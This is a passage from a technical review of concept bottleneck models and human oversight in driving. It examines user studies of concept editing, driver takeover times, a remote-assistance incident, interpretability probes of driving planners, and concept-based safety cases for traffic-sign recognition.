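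This comparison has a self-selection problem. People who chose to edit may have been more careful to begin with, while the label-only group still included its less careful members. Bogani and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the result, but they doubt that it explains all of it, because excluding the non-editors did not bring a comparable improvement in the email task.

Their detailed results make that answer less convincing. They compare groups by the odds of a right answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. In the sparrow task, the editable group's odds were 1.98 times those of unaided people, and leaving out the non-editors raised this to 2.69 times. Leaving them out of the email task also raised the ratio, from 1.65 to 2.04. Carefulness probably varied more in the sparrow task too, since 196 of the 551 recruits failed an attention check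 and were excluded, while the email study excluded only 38 of 401 people for any reason.

A comparison among the editors avoids some of this difficulty. Their odds of being right were 2.9 times as high on the photographs where they changed a concept as on those where they didn't. But they chose when to edit, and may have done so when they could see the bird's features clearly. A fairer test would require a random half of the participants to check every box before answering.

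It is also unclear whether editing helped people catch the model's errors. Accuracy rose from 60% to 65% on the two items in ten that the model got wrong, which added about 1 point to overall accuracy. It rose from 89% to 91% on the other eight, which added about 1.6 points. Bogani and colleagues nevertheless attribute the overall rise from 83% to 86% mainly to the items the model got wrong. Compared with the label-only group, the editors were significantly better only on the items the model got right.

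The display also showed each concept only as a yes-or-no box, although the label predictor received a score for each one. The same combination of boxes could therefore lead to different labels, as the instructions warned. An operator with such a display cannot check whether the output follows from the concepts.

Wrong concept readings can also make people distrust a correct label. Among people who could see but not change the sparrow concepts, the odds of accepting a correct label fell by 28% for each wrong concept. People who could edit the concepts showed no such fall. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.042), but it comes from an exploratory analysis in which no photograph had more than two wrong concepts.

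### Clinicians and card players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), twelve dermatology clinicians each looked at ten photographs and decided whether each showed malignant melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They could read and change 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". The CBM was right on seven of the ten photographs.

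When the clinicians changed no concepts, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of the photographs. When they changed a concept, they agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that clinicians who made no changes trusted the model too much, and that making changes brought trust closer to the model's accuracy.

They describe this as a difference between two groups of clinicians, but the percentages match counts of individual decisions (72 of 88 and 21 of 32). That allows another explanation. A clinician who already disagreed with a diagnosis had more reason to look for a wrong concept, so the disagreement may have caused the edit.

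High agreement does not prove over-reliance either, since a clinician and a model can agree because both are right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how such studies measure reliance, lists agreement and over-reliance as separate measures. A rough estimate of over-reliance, based on the totals that Furby and colleagues published, is that the clinicians rejected about half of the model's wrong diagnoses and about a tenth of its correct ones. These rates are close to the results for the sparrows.

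The clinicians were right 78.3% of the time, but no group worked without the model, so the study cannot show whether the model helped. Those who edited concepts were about as accurate as those who never did (78.6% and 78.0%). The edits made the concept readings more accurate but did not generally improve the model's diagnoses, and only 14 of the 93 edits changed its output. The twelve clinicians were too few to detect any but large effects, and they lacked the patient histories and extra images they might have in a clinic.

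The second study had 104 lay blackjack players, in eight groups that saw different amounts of information. A CBM read the cards and recommended a move. In tests, one version recommended a strategy guide's best move 98.9% of the time, and a deliberately weakened version did so 81.3% of the time. Players who saw the concepts made better moves than players who saw only the recommendation (p = 0.042). Editing the concepts brought no significant further gain, and only 23 of the 52 players who could edit did so.

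Players agreed with the model on 86.7% of moves with edits and 77.1% of moves without, and Furby and colleagues warn that this can lead to over-trust. Part of the increase comes from counting a move after an edit as agreement if it matched either the old or the new recommendation. Agreement with the original recommendation was almost the same with edits (76.7%) as without (77.1%). Players trusted the stronger model too little, following it on only about 80% of moves.

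The editing controls may have added to the confusion. Players had to move a slider between 0 and 1 even for concepts that are either true or false, such as whether the dealer's cards are worth 10, and Bogani and colleagues suggest that the values in between were hard to interpret.

### How many concepts can a person check?

Bogani and colleagues gave the sparrow model six concepts to limit the mental effort. They relied on *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), in which 125 people looked at photographs of scenes, marked each concept on a list as present or absent, and guessed which of four labels a model had chosen. The last row of the table shows results for people who saw ten example images for each label instead of concepts.

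| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts present that people found | Model's label guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

The third column covers only concepts that were in the image, so people overlooked more than two in five of the concepts present when the explanation used 32. The last column hardly changes, so the extra concepts took more time without helping people predict the model. Only 6% of participants preferred explanations with 64 concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32, while the standard bird models have 112.

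At 100 km/h, a car covers about 480 metres in the time these people took to check eight concepts, and almost 1.3 kilometres in the time they took to check 32. They were online workers without special training, and a driver who only glances at a display would need less time. Even so, a full check is possible only before or after a drive, or while the car is stopped. During a drive, the system would have to choose one or two concepts to show the driver, and that choice would determine which errors the driver could find.

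### Seconds at the wheel

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how drivers take back control of an automated car. One of these, an analysis of 520 cases, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, measured from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Averages for individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most studies also find that a minority of drivers are much slower than the rest, so a system designed for the average would give them too little time.

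According to Liang and colleagues, outcomes improve when drivers have somewhat more time than they need, but get worse when the request comes far too early, partly because drivers may take it for a false alarm. A concept layer that raised an alarm at every doubtful reading would risk the same reaction.

The danger can also continue after the driver starts to brake. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the shortest time to collision (the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed) was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2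 seconds after the switch-off.

In these recordings, drivers began 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering while the assistance was still on. These drivers could watch the road and the car's behaviour, and did not need a named concept to know that the gap was closing.

### Showing drivers what the car has detected

A display may be more useful when the car misses a hazard and gives no warning, which researchers call a silent failure. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers in a simulator and exposed each to six silent failures, such as missing a construction zone straight ahead. Some drivers saw labelled boxes, projected onto their view of the road, around everything the car had detected. Others saw the car's planned path, or both, or neither. If the car had missed a pedestrian, the pedestrian had no box, or the planned path ran through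 where they stood.

The boxes improved drivers' understanding of the situation the most, and the planned path raised their trust in the car the most. In the analysis, the displays appeared to improve takeovers mainly by making drivers more aware. This is early evidence because the study had only 12 drivers for each kind of display.

Of the driving studies here, this one comes closest to testing a concept display, but it differs in important ways. In the scripted simulation, the boxes always matched what the car had detected, so leakage could not make the display look right while the decision was wrong. Drivers also could not edit the boxes. And a driver must first see a pedestrian to notice that the box is missing, so the display mainly shows attentive drivers that the car has not detected someone they have already seen.

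Earlier studies of displaying a car's uncertainty had mixed results. According to *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026), one study found that a simple human-like symbol for uncertainty raised awareness and trust. In another, drivers who saw uncertainty as abstract bars trusted the automation less but took control sooner. The second outcome may be better for an alarm, but a designer who asked drivers only about trust would have rejected the bars.

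In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) also studied silent failures, with 24 drivers whose car steered towards a motorcyclist it had not detected. They compared two ways of sharing the steering wheel and found that drivers felt less in control when the car resisted their steering. This suggests that a correction has to be physically easy as well as correct.

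None of these driving studies tested a concept layer. They show how quickly drivers react and that seeing the car's detections can help, but not whether drivers would notice a wrong concept value or whether changing it would lead to a safer decision.

### When a car asks a person about a concept

Driverless-car companies already have people answer questions that resemble concept corrections. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car had stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the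 bus. Nobody was hurt.

In this case the car had stopped correctly, but the agent's false answer to a yes-or-no question about the scene led it to act incorrectly. The agent had good conditions, with clear weather, daylight, a stationary car and only one question to answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo explains that its agents respond when a car requests information rather than watching the cars continuously, and that the car can reject their advice. Under this system, a car is unlikely to request help when it is confidently wrong. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

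There is no public data on how often agents step in or how often they are wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and all of them declined to say how often their cars need help. All seven said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin case calls that claim into question. The companies that gave figures reported average one-way connection delays of 80 to 300 milliseconds. The connection is a small part of the total delay, since people needed about two seconds per concept in the study with eight concepts.

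### Errors that almost never happen

In the two CBM user studies, the model was wrong on 20% of the sparrows and 30% of the skin photographs. In the study by George and colleagues, drivers met a failure in every automated trial. A perception system fit for the road should make serious errors far less often, which changes how useful it is to have a person check it.

Suppose that a person rejects a share c of the model's wrong outputs and a share r of its correct ones. With two possible answers, checking makes the final decisions more accurate only if the model's error rate is greater than

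r / (c + r).

The people who edited sparrow concepts rejected 65% of the wrong labels and 9% of the correct ones. At those rates, editing improves accuracy only when the model is wrong more than about 12% of the time (0.09 / 0.74). The model in the study was wrong 20% of the time, and people improved on it. If they behaved the same way with a model that was wrong 1% of the time, then in 10,000 decisions they would fix 65 of its 100 errors and spoil 891 correct decisions.

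If a car's operator can only slow it down or take over, an unnecessary intervention is usually much less serious than a missed roadwork sign. In this example, checking would still be worthwhile if a missed error were at least 14 times as harmful as an unnecessary intervention. This difference favours letting operators make the vehicle more cautious over letting them overrule a warning, as the agent in Austin in effect did.

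People would probably reject fewer correct outputs from a model that was nearly always right, but they might also catch fewer of its errors. George and colleagues note that drivers who come to rely on automation become less vigilant and react more slowly. To measure this for a concept layer, an experiment would need to show people long stretches of correct readings with an occasional wrong one, and record how many of the wrong ones they noticed in time to act.

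## Do concepts carry the decision in driving systems?

Checking a car's concept readings is useful only if they affect how the car moves. Most of the experiments so far used classifiers, which turn one image into one label. A driving model turns several seconds of video into a path and usually also receives the car's speed and recent movements, so its decisions can bypass the concepts in more ways.

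### Readable, influential and mediating concepts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner sets the car's speed for the next moment with the formula

target speed = 0.95 × current speed − 2 × hazard reading,

where the hazard reading is 1 if something blocks the lane and 0 otherwise. At 50 km/h, the target is 47.5 km/h on a clear road and 45.5 km/h with an obstacle ahead.

A concept is **readable** if someone can recover it from the model's internal state. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on that state. The hazard in this planner is perfectly readable, and it would still be readable if its weight were 0 instead of 2.

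A concept is **influential** if changing its internal value, with everything else fixed, changes the decision. The hazard reading is influential here, but an operator correcting it from 0 to 1 would change the speed by only 2 km/h, which would not prevent a collision.

A set of concepts **mediates** a decision if all influence on the decision passes through those concepts and each value represents what its name describes. If the operator's screen shows only the hazard reading, the planner fails this test, because the current speed also affects the target. If the screen shows both values, the planner passes, even though the car still hits the obstacle. Mediation doesn't guarantee a good decision, but here it would let an auditor see that the planner gives the hazard too little weight.

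Researchers can test what influences a driving system's path by changing the scene or by changing a value inside the system. Adding an obstacle to the road shows whether obstacles affect the path, but not which internal values carry the effect. If researchers change an internal value and the path changes, they know the value matters, but it may not stand for an obstacle.

### Concept scores for driving video

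*Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan et al., 2023) is an early application of a concept bottleneck to driving video. Its 643 concepts are sentences such as "a photo of a car driving on a highway". The language model GPT-3.5 wrote some of them, and others came from the scene descriptions in nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city drives.

CLIP converts each video frame and each sentence describing a concept into a vector. The concept's score for a frame is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is highest when they point the same way. A Longformer, a network designed for long sequences, takes the scores for up to 240 frames and predicts the steering angle or the distance to the vehicle ahead. Echterhoff and colleagues compared these predictions with recordings of real drives, but did not have the model drive a car.

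The table gives average absolute errors, with distances in metres. GapFormer is an earlier system for predicting following distance.

| Input or system | Steering, highway | Distance, highway | Steering, city | Distance, city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet with GapFormer | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| ResNet with Longformer | 0.03 | 3.79 | 5.87 | 26.5 |
| All 643 concepts | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 4.21 |
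| 100 random concepts | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 48 random concepts | 0.30 | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the full list did worse because many of its sentences are nearly identical, and because small images lack the detail needed to tell two road signs apart. But it is hard to explain an error of only 2 centimetres by the meaning of 48 randomly chosen sentences. The Longformer also received the car's past speeds, steering angles and distances to the vehicle ahead. Distance changes little from one frame to the next, so this history probably explains much of the accuracy. The history is a side channel around the concepts, although the paper writes the model as f(g(x)). The ResNet version had the same history and still had an error of 26.5 metres in the city, which suggests that training was also unreliable.

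The concepts were often wrong. Crowdworkers watched 50 short videos from each dataset and counted how many of the three displayed concepts were correct. Their individual answers imply that about 58% of the concepts were correct for the city videos and 52% for the highway videos.

The study therefore shows that some concepts can be read from driving video. The concept scores feed the label predictor, so they can influence its output, but Echterhoff and colleagues did not alter a concept to see whether the prediction would change. They assumed that the concepts mediate the prediction and left test-time corrections to future work.

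Later, *Enhancing Interpretability in Autonomous Driving Models* (Peng, 2025) added concept bottleneck layers to a transformer-based driving model, with similar or better accuracy. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) instead trained a model to use distinct, localised image features. These features show where in the image the evidence is, but they have no names for an operator to check or correct.

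### A concept layer in a robotaxi

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) is the closest thing to a full concept bottleneck in a real car. Researchers at MIT and the driverless-car company Motional built it, and Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. *Nature* published the final version of the paper in September 2026.

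CW-Net inserts a concept classifier into the middle of an existing planner, the network that chooses the car's path. The classifier turns the planner's internal values into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner scores the possible paths using only the classifier's outputs. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the team trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples and to imitate the original planner's decisions.

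CW-Net's driving performance was within 1% of the original planner's, but its concept accuracy was only 54%, with an F1 score of 0.31. One possible explanation is that many of the concept errors did not affect the path, and another is leakage. Rounding the concept outputs, as in the robot experiments, would help distinguish between the two.

Even inaccurate concepts helped explain a self-driving car's behaviour in some cases. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a test in which the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. This false reading was useful because the planner's choice depended on it. A separate classifier that correctly reported an empty road would have left the stop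 unexplained.

In another test, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist. The safety driver assumed the planner had responded to the cyclist, but the display indicated that it had not. The planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency system had applied the brakes. The safety driver became more cautious around the cyclist after seeing the display.

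Tomov also writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking, and that the display can name that concept. The cyclist case contradicts this, because the braking came from a system outside the concept layer. CW-Net can at most mediate the planner's choice of path, and the car's movement also depends on its backup systems. An operator therefore needs to see which system is in control as well as what the planner has detected.

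In a case involving the concept "close to vehicle", Kenny and colleagues used a variant that computes the concepts in parallel with the path. The path therefore did not depend on the displayed concepts, and the display showed only what could be read from the model.

MIT News reports that in online studies using recorded situations from Las Vegas, people who saw CW-Net's explanations were significantly better at predicting what the car would do. Better predictions can help a safety driver, but they don't show that correcting a concept would improve the car's path.

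The main version of CW-Net is wired so that the path scores depend on the scene only through the concept outputs. This meets the structural half of mediation, but 54% accuracy is weak evidence that the outputs represent the concepts they are named after.

### When a model detects a hazard and drives into it

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo et al., 2026) studies Alpamayo-1.5, a model that receives camera images and the car's recent movements, writes out its reasoning, and then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The model has no concept layer. The paper examines whether unsafe paths arise because the model fails to represent a hazard, because it cannot generate a safe path, or because the hazard has too little effect on the path.

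The experiment used pairs of scenes in the driving simulator CARLA that were identical except for a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead in the car's lane. There were 144 scenes with obstacles from six sites, and 91 more from six other sites with different layouts and appearances. The main measure was footprint intrusion, the share of planned paths on which the car's outline would overlap the obstacle's. It was 58.1% at the first six sites and 65.0% at the other six.

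A linear probe on the model's visual representation detected obstacles with an AUC of 0.998. Yet in every scene with an obstacle at 8 to 12 metres, the model planned a path into it. Many of these paths included hard braking, but too late to avoid the obstacle. A display based on the probe would have correctly shown that there was an obstacle ahead, but not that the planned path led into it.

Cercola and colleagues removed one input at a time in 120 recorded scenes to see what the path depended on instead. Removing the history of the car's movements changed the planned forward motion roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The ratio was similar in a separate set of 120 recordings that showed unusual events, such as construction zones and dense pedestrian traffic. Vision had relatively more influence on the planned sideways motion.

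They also found that, across 273 recorded scenes, the planned distance had a correlation of 0.645 with the car's speed and 0.009 with the distance to an object. This is weaker evidence than the matched scenes, where only the obstacle differed, because most of the objects in the recorded scenes were parked at the curb and the car had no need to brake.

The model's written reasoning had little effect on forward motion either. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways, 8 metres ahead, the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance increased slightly, by 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changed the image, so this test does not isolate the text's effect. But swapping only the text between recorded scenes had the smallest effect on forward motion of any input they tested.

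The model still failed when it could update its plan as the car approached the hazard. In 24 simulated scenes where a vehicle ahead stopped and the car had to brake to avoid it, the car slowed by about 2 metres per second more than when the vehicle kept moving, but still hit the vehicle in 13 scenes. The hazard was readable and influenced the path somewhat, but not enough to prevent these collisions.

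### Giving the hazard more influence

Cercola and colleagues then tested whether the same model could plan a safe stop if the hazard had more influence. Alpamayo-1.5 starts with a random path and improves it in small steps. At each step, they added a push away from paths that went too far:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt · v(xₖ) − ηₖ∇E(xₖ).

Here xₖ is the path after k steps, v is the model's own adjustment, Δt is the step size, and E is a penalty that grows when the path passes the latest safe stopping point. ∇E points in the direction that increases the penalty fastest, and ηₖ sets how strongly each step pushes the path the opposite way. The model's weights do not change.

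The safe stopping distance, measured from the car's rear axle, is the estimated distance to the obstacle's centre minus half the obstacle's length, the distance from the axle to the car's front, and a safety margin. With invented values of 20, 2, 4 and 2 metres, the axle may travel 12 metres, which leaves a gap of 2 metres. If the true distance is still 20 metres but the estimate is 23, the axle may travel 15 metres, which would put the car's front 1 metre inside the obstacle.

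The researchers first supplied the obstacle's exact position and size, then replaced these with a fixed obstacle length and estimates from the model's own visual representation. The pooled readout summarises the whole image with averages and similar statistics, while the attention readout keeps information about where things are.

| Source of the constraint | Intrusion, first sites | Intrusion, new sites |
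|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 58.1% | 65.0% |
| Pooled readout, wide camera | 13.4% | 28.6% |
| Pooled readout, wide and telephoto cameras | 16.1% | 18.5% |
| Attention readout, wide camera | 16.3% | 11.7% |
| Exact position and size | 14.5% | 6.0% |

With exact information, all the remaining intrusions at the first sites involved obstacles 8 metres ahead, where a car or truck left no room to stop. The model could therefore generate safe paths but usually did not do so by itself. In the 24 simulated scenes that required braking, an exact constraint that was always on reduced collisions from 13 to zero.

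On the new sites, the pooled readout reduced intrusion only from 65.0% to 28.6%, even though the probe had detected obstacles almost perfectly. A stopping constraint also needs an accurate distance, and the pooled readout's average error was 3.28 metres. It tended to place nearby obstacles too far away. The attention readout lowered the average error to 2.21 metres and intrusion to 11.7%. The pooled readout had achieved low intrusion at the first sites, but it also made the car plan to travel 4.63 metres less on clear roads.

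The readouts worked much worse on other imagery. When the researchers applied them unchanged to NuRec, a simulator that reconstructs scenes from recorded drives, the hazard readout could no longer tell scenes with a hazard from scenes without one. Refitting it on NuRec images helped, but it still distinguished vehicles from empty road more easily than stopped vehicles from moving ones. An operator might therefore see a "hazard" reading that mostly indicated the presence of a vehicle.

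The intervention makes the hazard more influential, but the model is still not a concept bottleneck because the car's speed history and unnamed visual features also affect the path directly. The hazards were all simulated, so the percentages don't estimate how often such a car would crash on real roads.

A second driving model, Senna, had a similar problem. It chose to slow down or stop in 12% of scenes with a hazard and 12% of matched scenes without one, even though it often described the stopped vehicle. Ordinary tests can miss this failure because they contain few moments when a moving car must brake for a stationary obstacle. In the recorded scenes, only 2.5% of Alpamayo's paths overlapped an object.

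### Concepts extracted after training

Other researchers look for concepts inside driving models that are already trained. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal vector x as a combination of learned directions:

x ≈ Dz.

The columns of D are the directions, and each value in z measures how strongly one of them is present. Training allows only a few of these values to be active at a time, in the hope that each will stand for something recognisable. People name the directions afterwards, usually by looking at the images that activate them most, whereas a concept bottleneck starts with named concepts.

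In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) applied this method to two driving models, GTRS and iPad. GTRS scores many possible paths, with separate outputs for collisions, traffic-light compliance, progress and other criteria, and selects the best path. They placed a sparse autoencoder with 256 units just before these outputs and allowed 64 units to be active for each path.

To link the units to the choice of path, they first used gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each unit would affect each output. They then tested the strongest candidates directly by setting one unit at a time to its average value and measuring the change:

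influence of unit i on output h = E[|f_h(z) − f_h(z with zᵢ set to its average)|].

A group of units that responded to a car ahead affected every output. For paths likely to hit that car, these units strongly affected the collision scores, as they should. But one of the units also influenced the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the training data, where a car close in front often means traffic is waiting at a light.

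A red light and a stopped vehicle ahead do not always occur together. A car may be the first to reach a red light, or may wait behind a delivery van where there is no light. Ordinary tests would barely reveal a problem, because the selected paths scored 0.9987 out of 1 for traffic-light compliance. In iPad, removing the rear camera's image left the units unchanged, so that camera apparently did not affect the decision.

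They then switched off three GTRS units that seemed to harm several scores. In the next table, the overall driving score and its components run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Measure | All units | Three units off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
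| Keeping a safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |

The original model without the autoencoder scored 0.524, so the edited version was better than both. The edited version also made about 16% less progress, which suggests that part of the improvement came from more cautious driving. The experiment shows that these units influence the decision, but the paper does not name any of the three. An engineer could use such an edit to improve the model, but could not tell an operator which concept the edit had removed.

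Inserting the autoencoder lowered the driving score from 0.524 to 0.497, although it reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the internal vectors. The remaining 0.5% seems to have mattered for some decisions. With the autoencoder in place, all information reaches the outputs through its 256 units, but not through named concepts. Motzkus and Bernhard say that giving every unit a clear meaning is generally not feasible.

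### Does a visual concept have the expected effect?

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas et al., 2026) tests both what activates an extracted concept and what happens when someone changes it. The planner receives one front-camera image, the car's past movements, and an instruction to go straight, left or right. It combines these inputs in a single vector, proposes 50 paths and selects one. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on that vector, with 384 units that they call features.

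The features formed four groups, which corresponded to slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. The most active group predicted the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy. The planner received this instruction as an input, so it is unsurprising that it can be read from the features.

To measure how much the camera mattered, they ran the planner on 9,000 images, combining each with all three instructions and two movement histories. The image alone explained 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs explained another 18.5%. The instruction and the history explained the remaining two thirds without the image. These figures describe the features, not the path, but they give engineers reason not to assume that an extracted concept is mainly visual.

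The researchers then edited the images by changing green lights to red or adding stop signs or pedestrians, while keeping the instruction and history unchanged. For each edit, they recorded which features responded most. In a separate test, they increased each of those features directly and measured whether planned braking increased.

If the system braked because of the visual concepts its features represent, raising a feature that increases when a red light appears should increase braking. The effect on braking was in the expected direction in only 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation between a feature's visual response and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one explains only about 3% of the variation in the other. A feature can therefore respond to a red light without causing the car to brake.

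Some features did have reliable effects. Raising feature 137 increased braking in every scene where it was tested, by an average of 0.715 standard deviations. But it was the best of the active features for increasing braking, and a strong effect on braking does not establish which hazard the feature represents.

The image edits also had faults. One edit that added a stop sign also warped the scene and deleted parked cars, so a feature might have responded to the missing cars. Gagvani and colleagues tested only single planned paths, so they did not observe how the changes would affect a car moving through traffic.

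In both autoencoder studies, the researchers changed selected units and left the others alone, which tests influence. To test mediation, they would have to hold every named unit fixed, replace all the others with values from a different scene, and check whether the path stayed the same. The path would probably change in the planner that Gagvani and colleagues studied, because the four named groups contain only 161 of its 384 features.

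## Can concept readings support a safety case or warn of a failure?

A carmaker has to argue that a driving system is safe before selling it, and something has to catch its failures once it is on the road. Concept readings could help with both. A safety argument that uses them needs evidence that they mean what their names suggest, while a failure alarm can work with less evidence of this.

### What a safety case has to contain

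A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular context. Test results alone are not enough because, as *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) explains, the argument has to show how each piece of evidence helps rule out unreasonable risk. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, strategies that split it into smaller claims, and the supporting evidence at the bottom. Notes at the side record context and assumptions.

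In a safety case for the roadwork detector, the main claim might be that the car prompts the driver reliably enough at construction zones. This depends on the camera capturing the sign, the classifier recognising it, and the prompt reaching the driver in time. A concept layer can only help show that the classifier recognises the sign.

Costa de Araujo and colleagues name three standards that apply to such a system:

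- ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns faults such as a broken sensor. It requires an argument that the system is functionally safe.
- ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken, for example when a working network misreads a dirty sign. The argument has to show that the network's weaknesses will not lead to hazardous behaviour.
- ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles and was still a draft at the time of their study. It asks for an argument that the AI function meets its safety requirements with sufficient confidence.

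A fourth standard, UL 4600, prescribes what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle must contain, according to *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022).

*The missing link* (2021) offers a template for the perception part of the argument, in which every claim is an upper limit on a probability. The template limits the misperception rate under each condition, then combines these limits into an overall one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of roadwork signs appear in rain. If the classifier misses at most 2% of those signs and at most 0.1% of the others, its overall miss rate is at most 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.29%. A statement about concepts also needs a number and a condition to be useful in such an argument, such as "the detector misses the construction-site symbol on at most 2% of signs in rain".

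### Traffic signs as lists of concepts

The roadwork example comes from a study by Costa de Araujo and colleagues, which they describe as the first to use concept-based models for safety arguments. They wanted to narrow what safety engineers call the semantic gap, the difference between what people intend a system to do and what is written in its specification. An ordinary classifier's specification contains little more than "recognise roadwork signs", and the rest has to come from the training pictures.

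The study used a standard set of German traffic-sign photographs with 43 classes and described the classes with 43 concepts. The matching numbers are a coincidence. The concepts fall into five groups: main colour, border colour, shape, number and symbol. Each class has a unique list of concepts.

The concepts made it possible to write more detailed requirements. An ordinary network had to reach a minimum recall and a minimum precision on roadwork signs. The CBM also had to reach a minimum recall on those signs for each of the concepts "white", "red border", "triangular" and "construction-site symbol".

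These extra requirements are weaker than they look. If the detector finds each of the four concepts on 99% of roadwork signs, it may find all four together on as few as 96%, because the misses can fall on different images. A detector that reported the symbol on every sign would also have perfect recall for it, even though many of those reports would be false. An engineer should therefore set limits on the share of signs with any of the four concepts wrong and on false reports of each concept.

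The researchers trained the CBM sequentially with hard concepts and compared it with an ordinary network with the same design as the concept detector, running each 50 times.

| Measure | CBM | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 97.34% | 99.06% |
| Average recall across the classes | 95.72% | 98.63% |
| Accuracy of the best run | 98.15% | 99.55% |

The CBM made almost three times as many errors. On roadwork signs alone, its average recall was about two percentage points lower, and its best run missed one sign. A safety case would have to justify that loss. Costa de Araujo and colleagues attribute the loss partly to rounding the concepts, which they did to prevent leakage, and suggest that better tuning could reduce it.

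### What 12,630 test images can prove

The test images were sorted into four groups to see whether labels and concepts agreed. An image with even one wrong concept went in the right-hand column.

| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | 12,288 | 57 |
| Label wrong | 0 | 285 |

All 285 wrong labels came with a wrong concept, so an engineer who knows the true concepts can trace each error to the detector. The researchers see the close match between concepts and labels as support for a traceable safety argument.

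Zero errors on 12,288 images is weaker evidence than it seems. With hard concepts and one concept list per class, all correct readings of a class are identical, so the label predictor received at most 43 different inputs. An engineer could run the same check without any images by entering the 43 lists directly.

That is still an advantage for a safety case. The engineer could also enter every list again with one concept changed at a time, which takes another 43 × 43 = 1,849 inputs, and see which single mistakes change the output. An ordinary image classifier has far too many possible inputs to check this way. After these checks, almost all the remaining uncertainty is in the concept detector.

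The table gives little evidence about whether the detector responds to the named properties. The researchers assigned the concepts by class, so every roadwork sign has the same list, even one with mud over its symbol. As with the bird lists, a network could produce much the same table by recognising the whole sign and outputting the list for its class.

One of the published errors fits that explanation. The detector labelled a blurred "beware of ice or snow" sign, which is white and triangular with a red border, as blue and round with an arrow pointing to the bottom right. The seven wrong concepts together described a "keep right" sign. Separate detectors for colour, shape and symbol would be unlikely to make such consistent mistakes, although a badly degraded picture could have misled all of them. Altered signs, such as a blue triangle with a construction-site symbol, would provide a better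 test. A detector that reads each concept separately should report what is there, while one that recognises whole signs would probably report the concepts of a familiar sign.

The 57 images with a right label and a wrong concept are also hard to interpret. In one, the detector added a red border to an "end of 80 km/h limit" sign, perhaps because of a dark background, and the label predictor still gave the right answer. The predictor may tolerate the detector's small mistakes, but because it was trained on the detector's outputs, it may also have learned to exploit them, as hard models can. The researchers call such cases worrying because the displayed concepts no longer explain the label.

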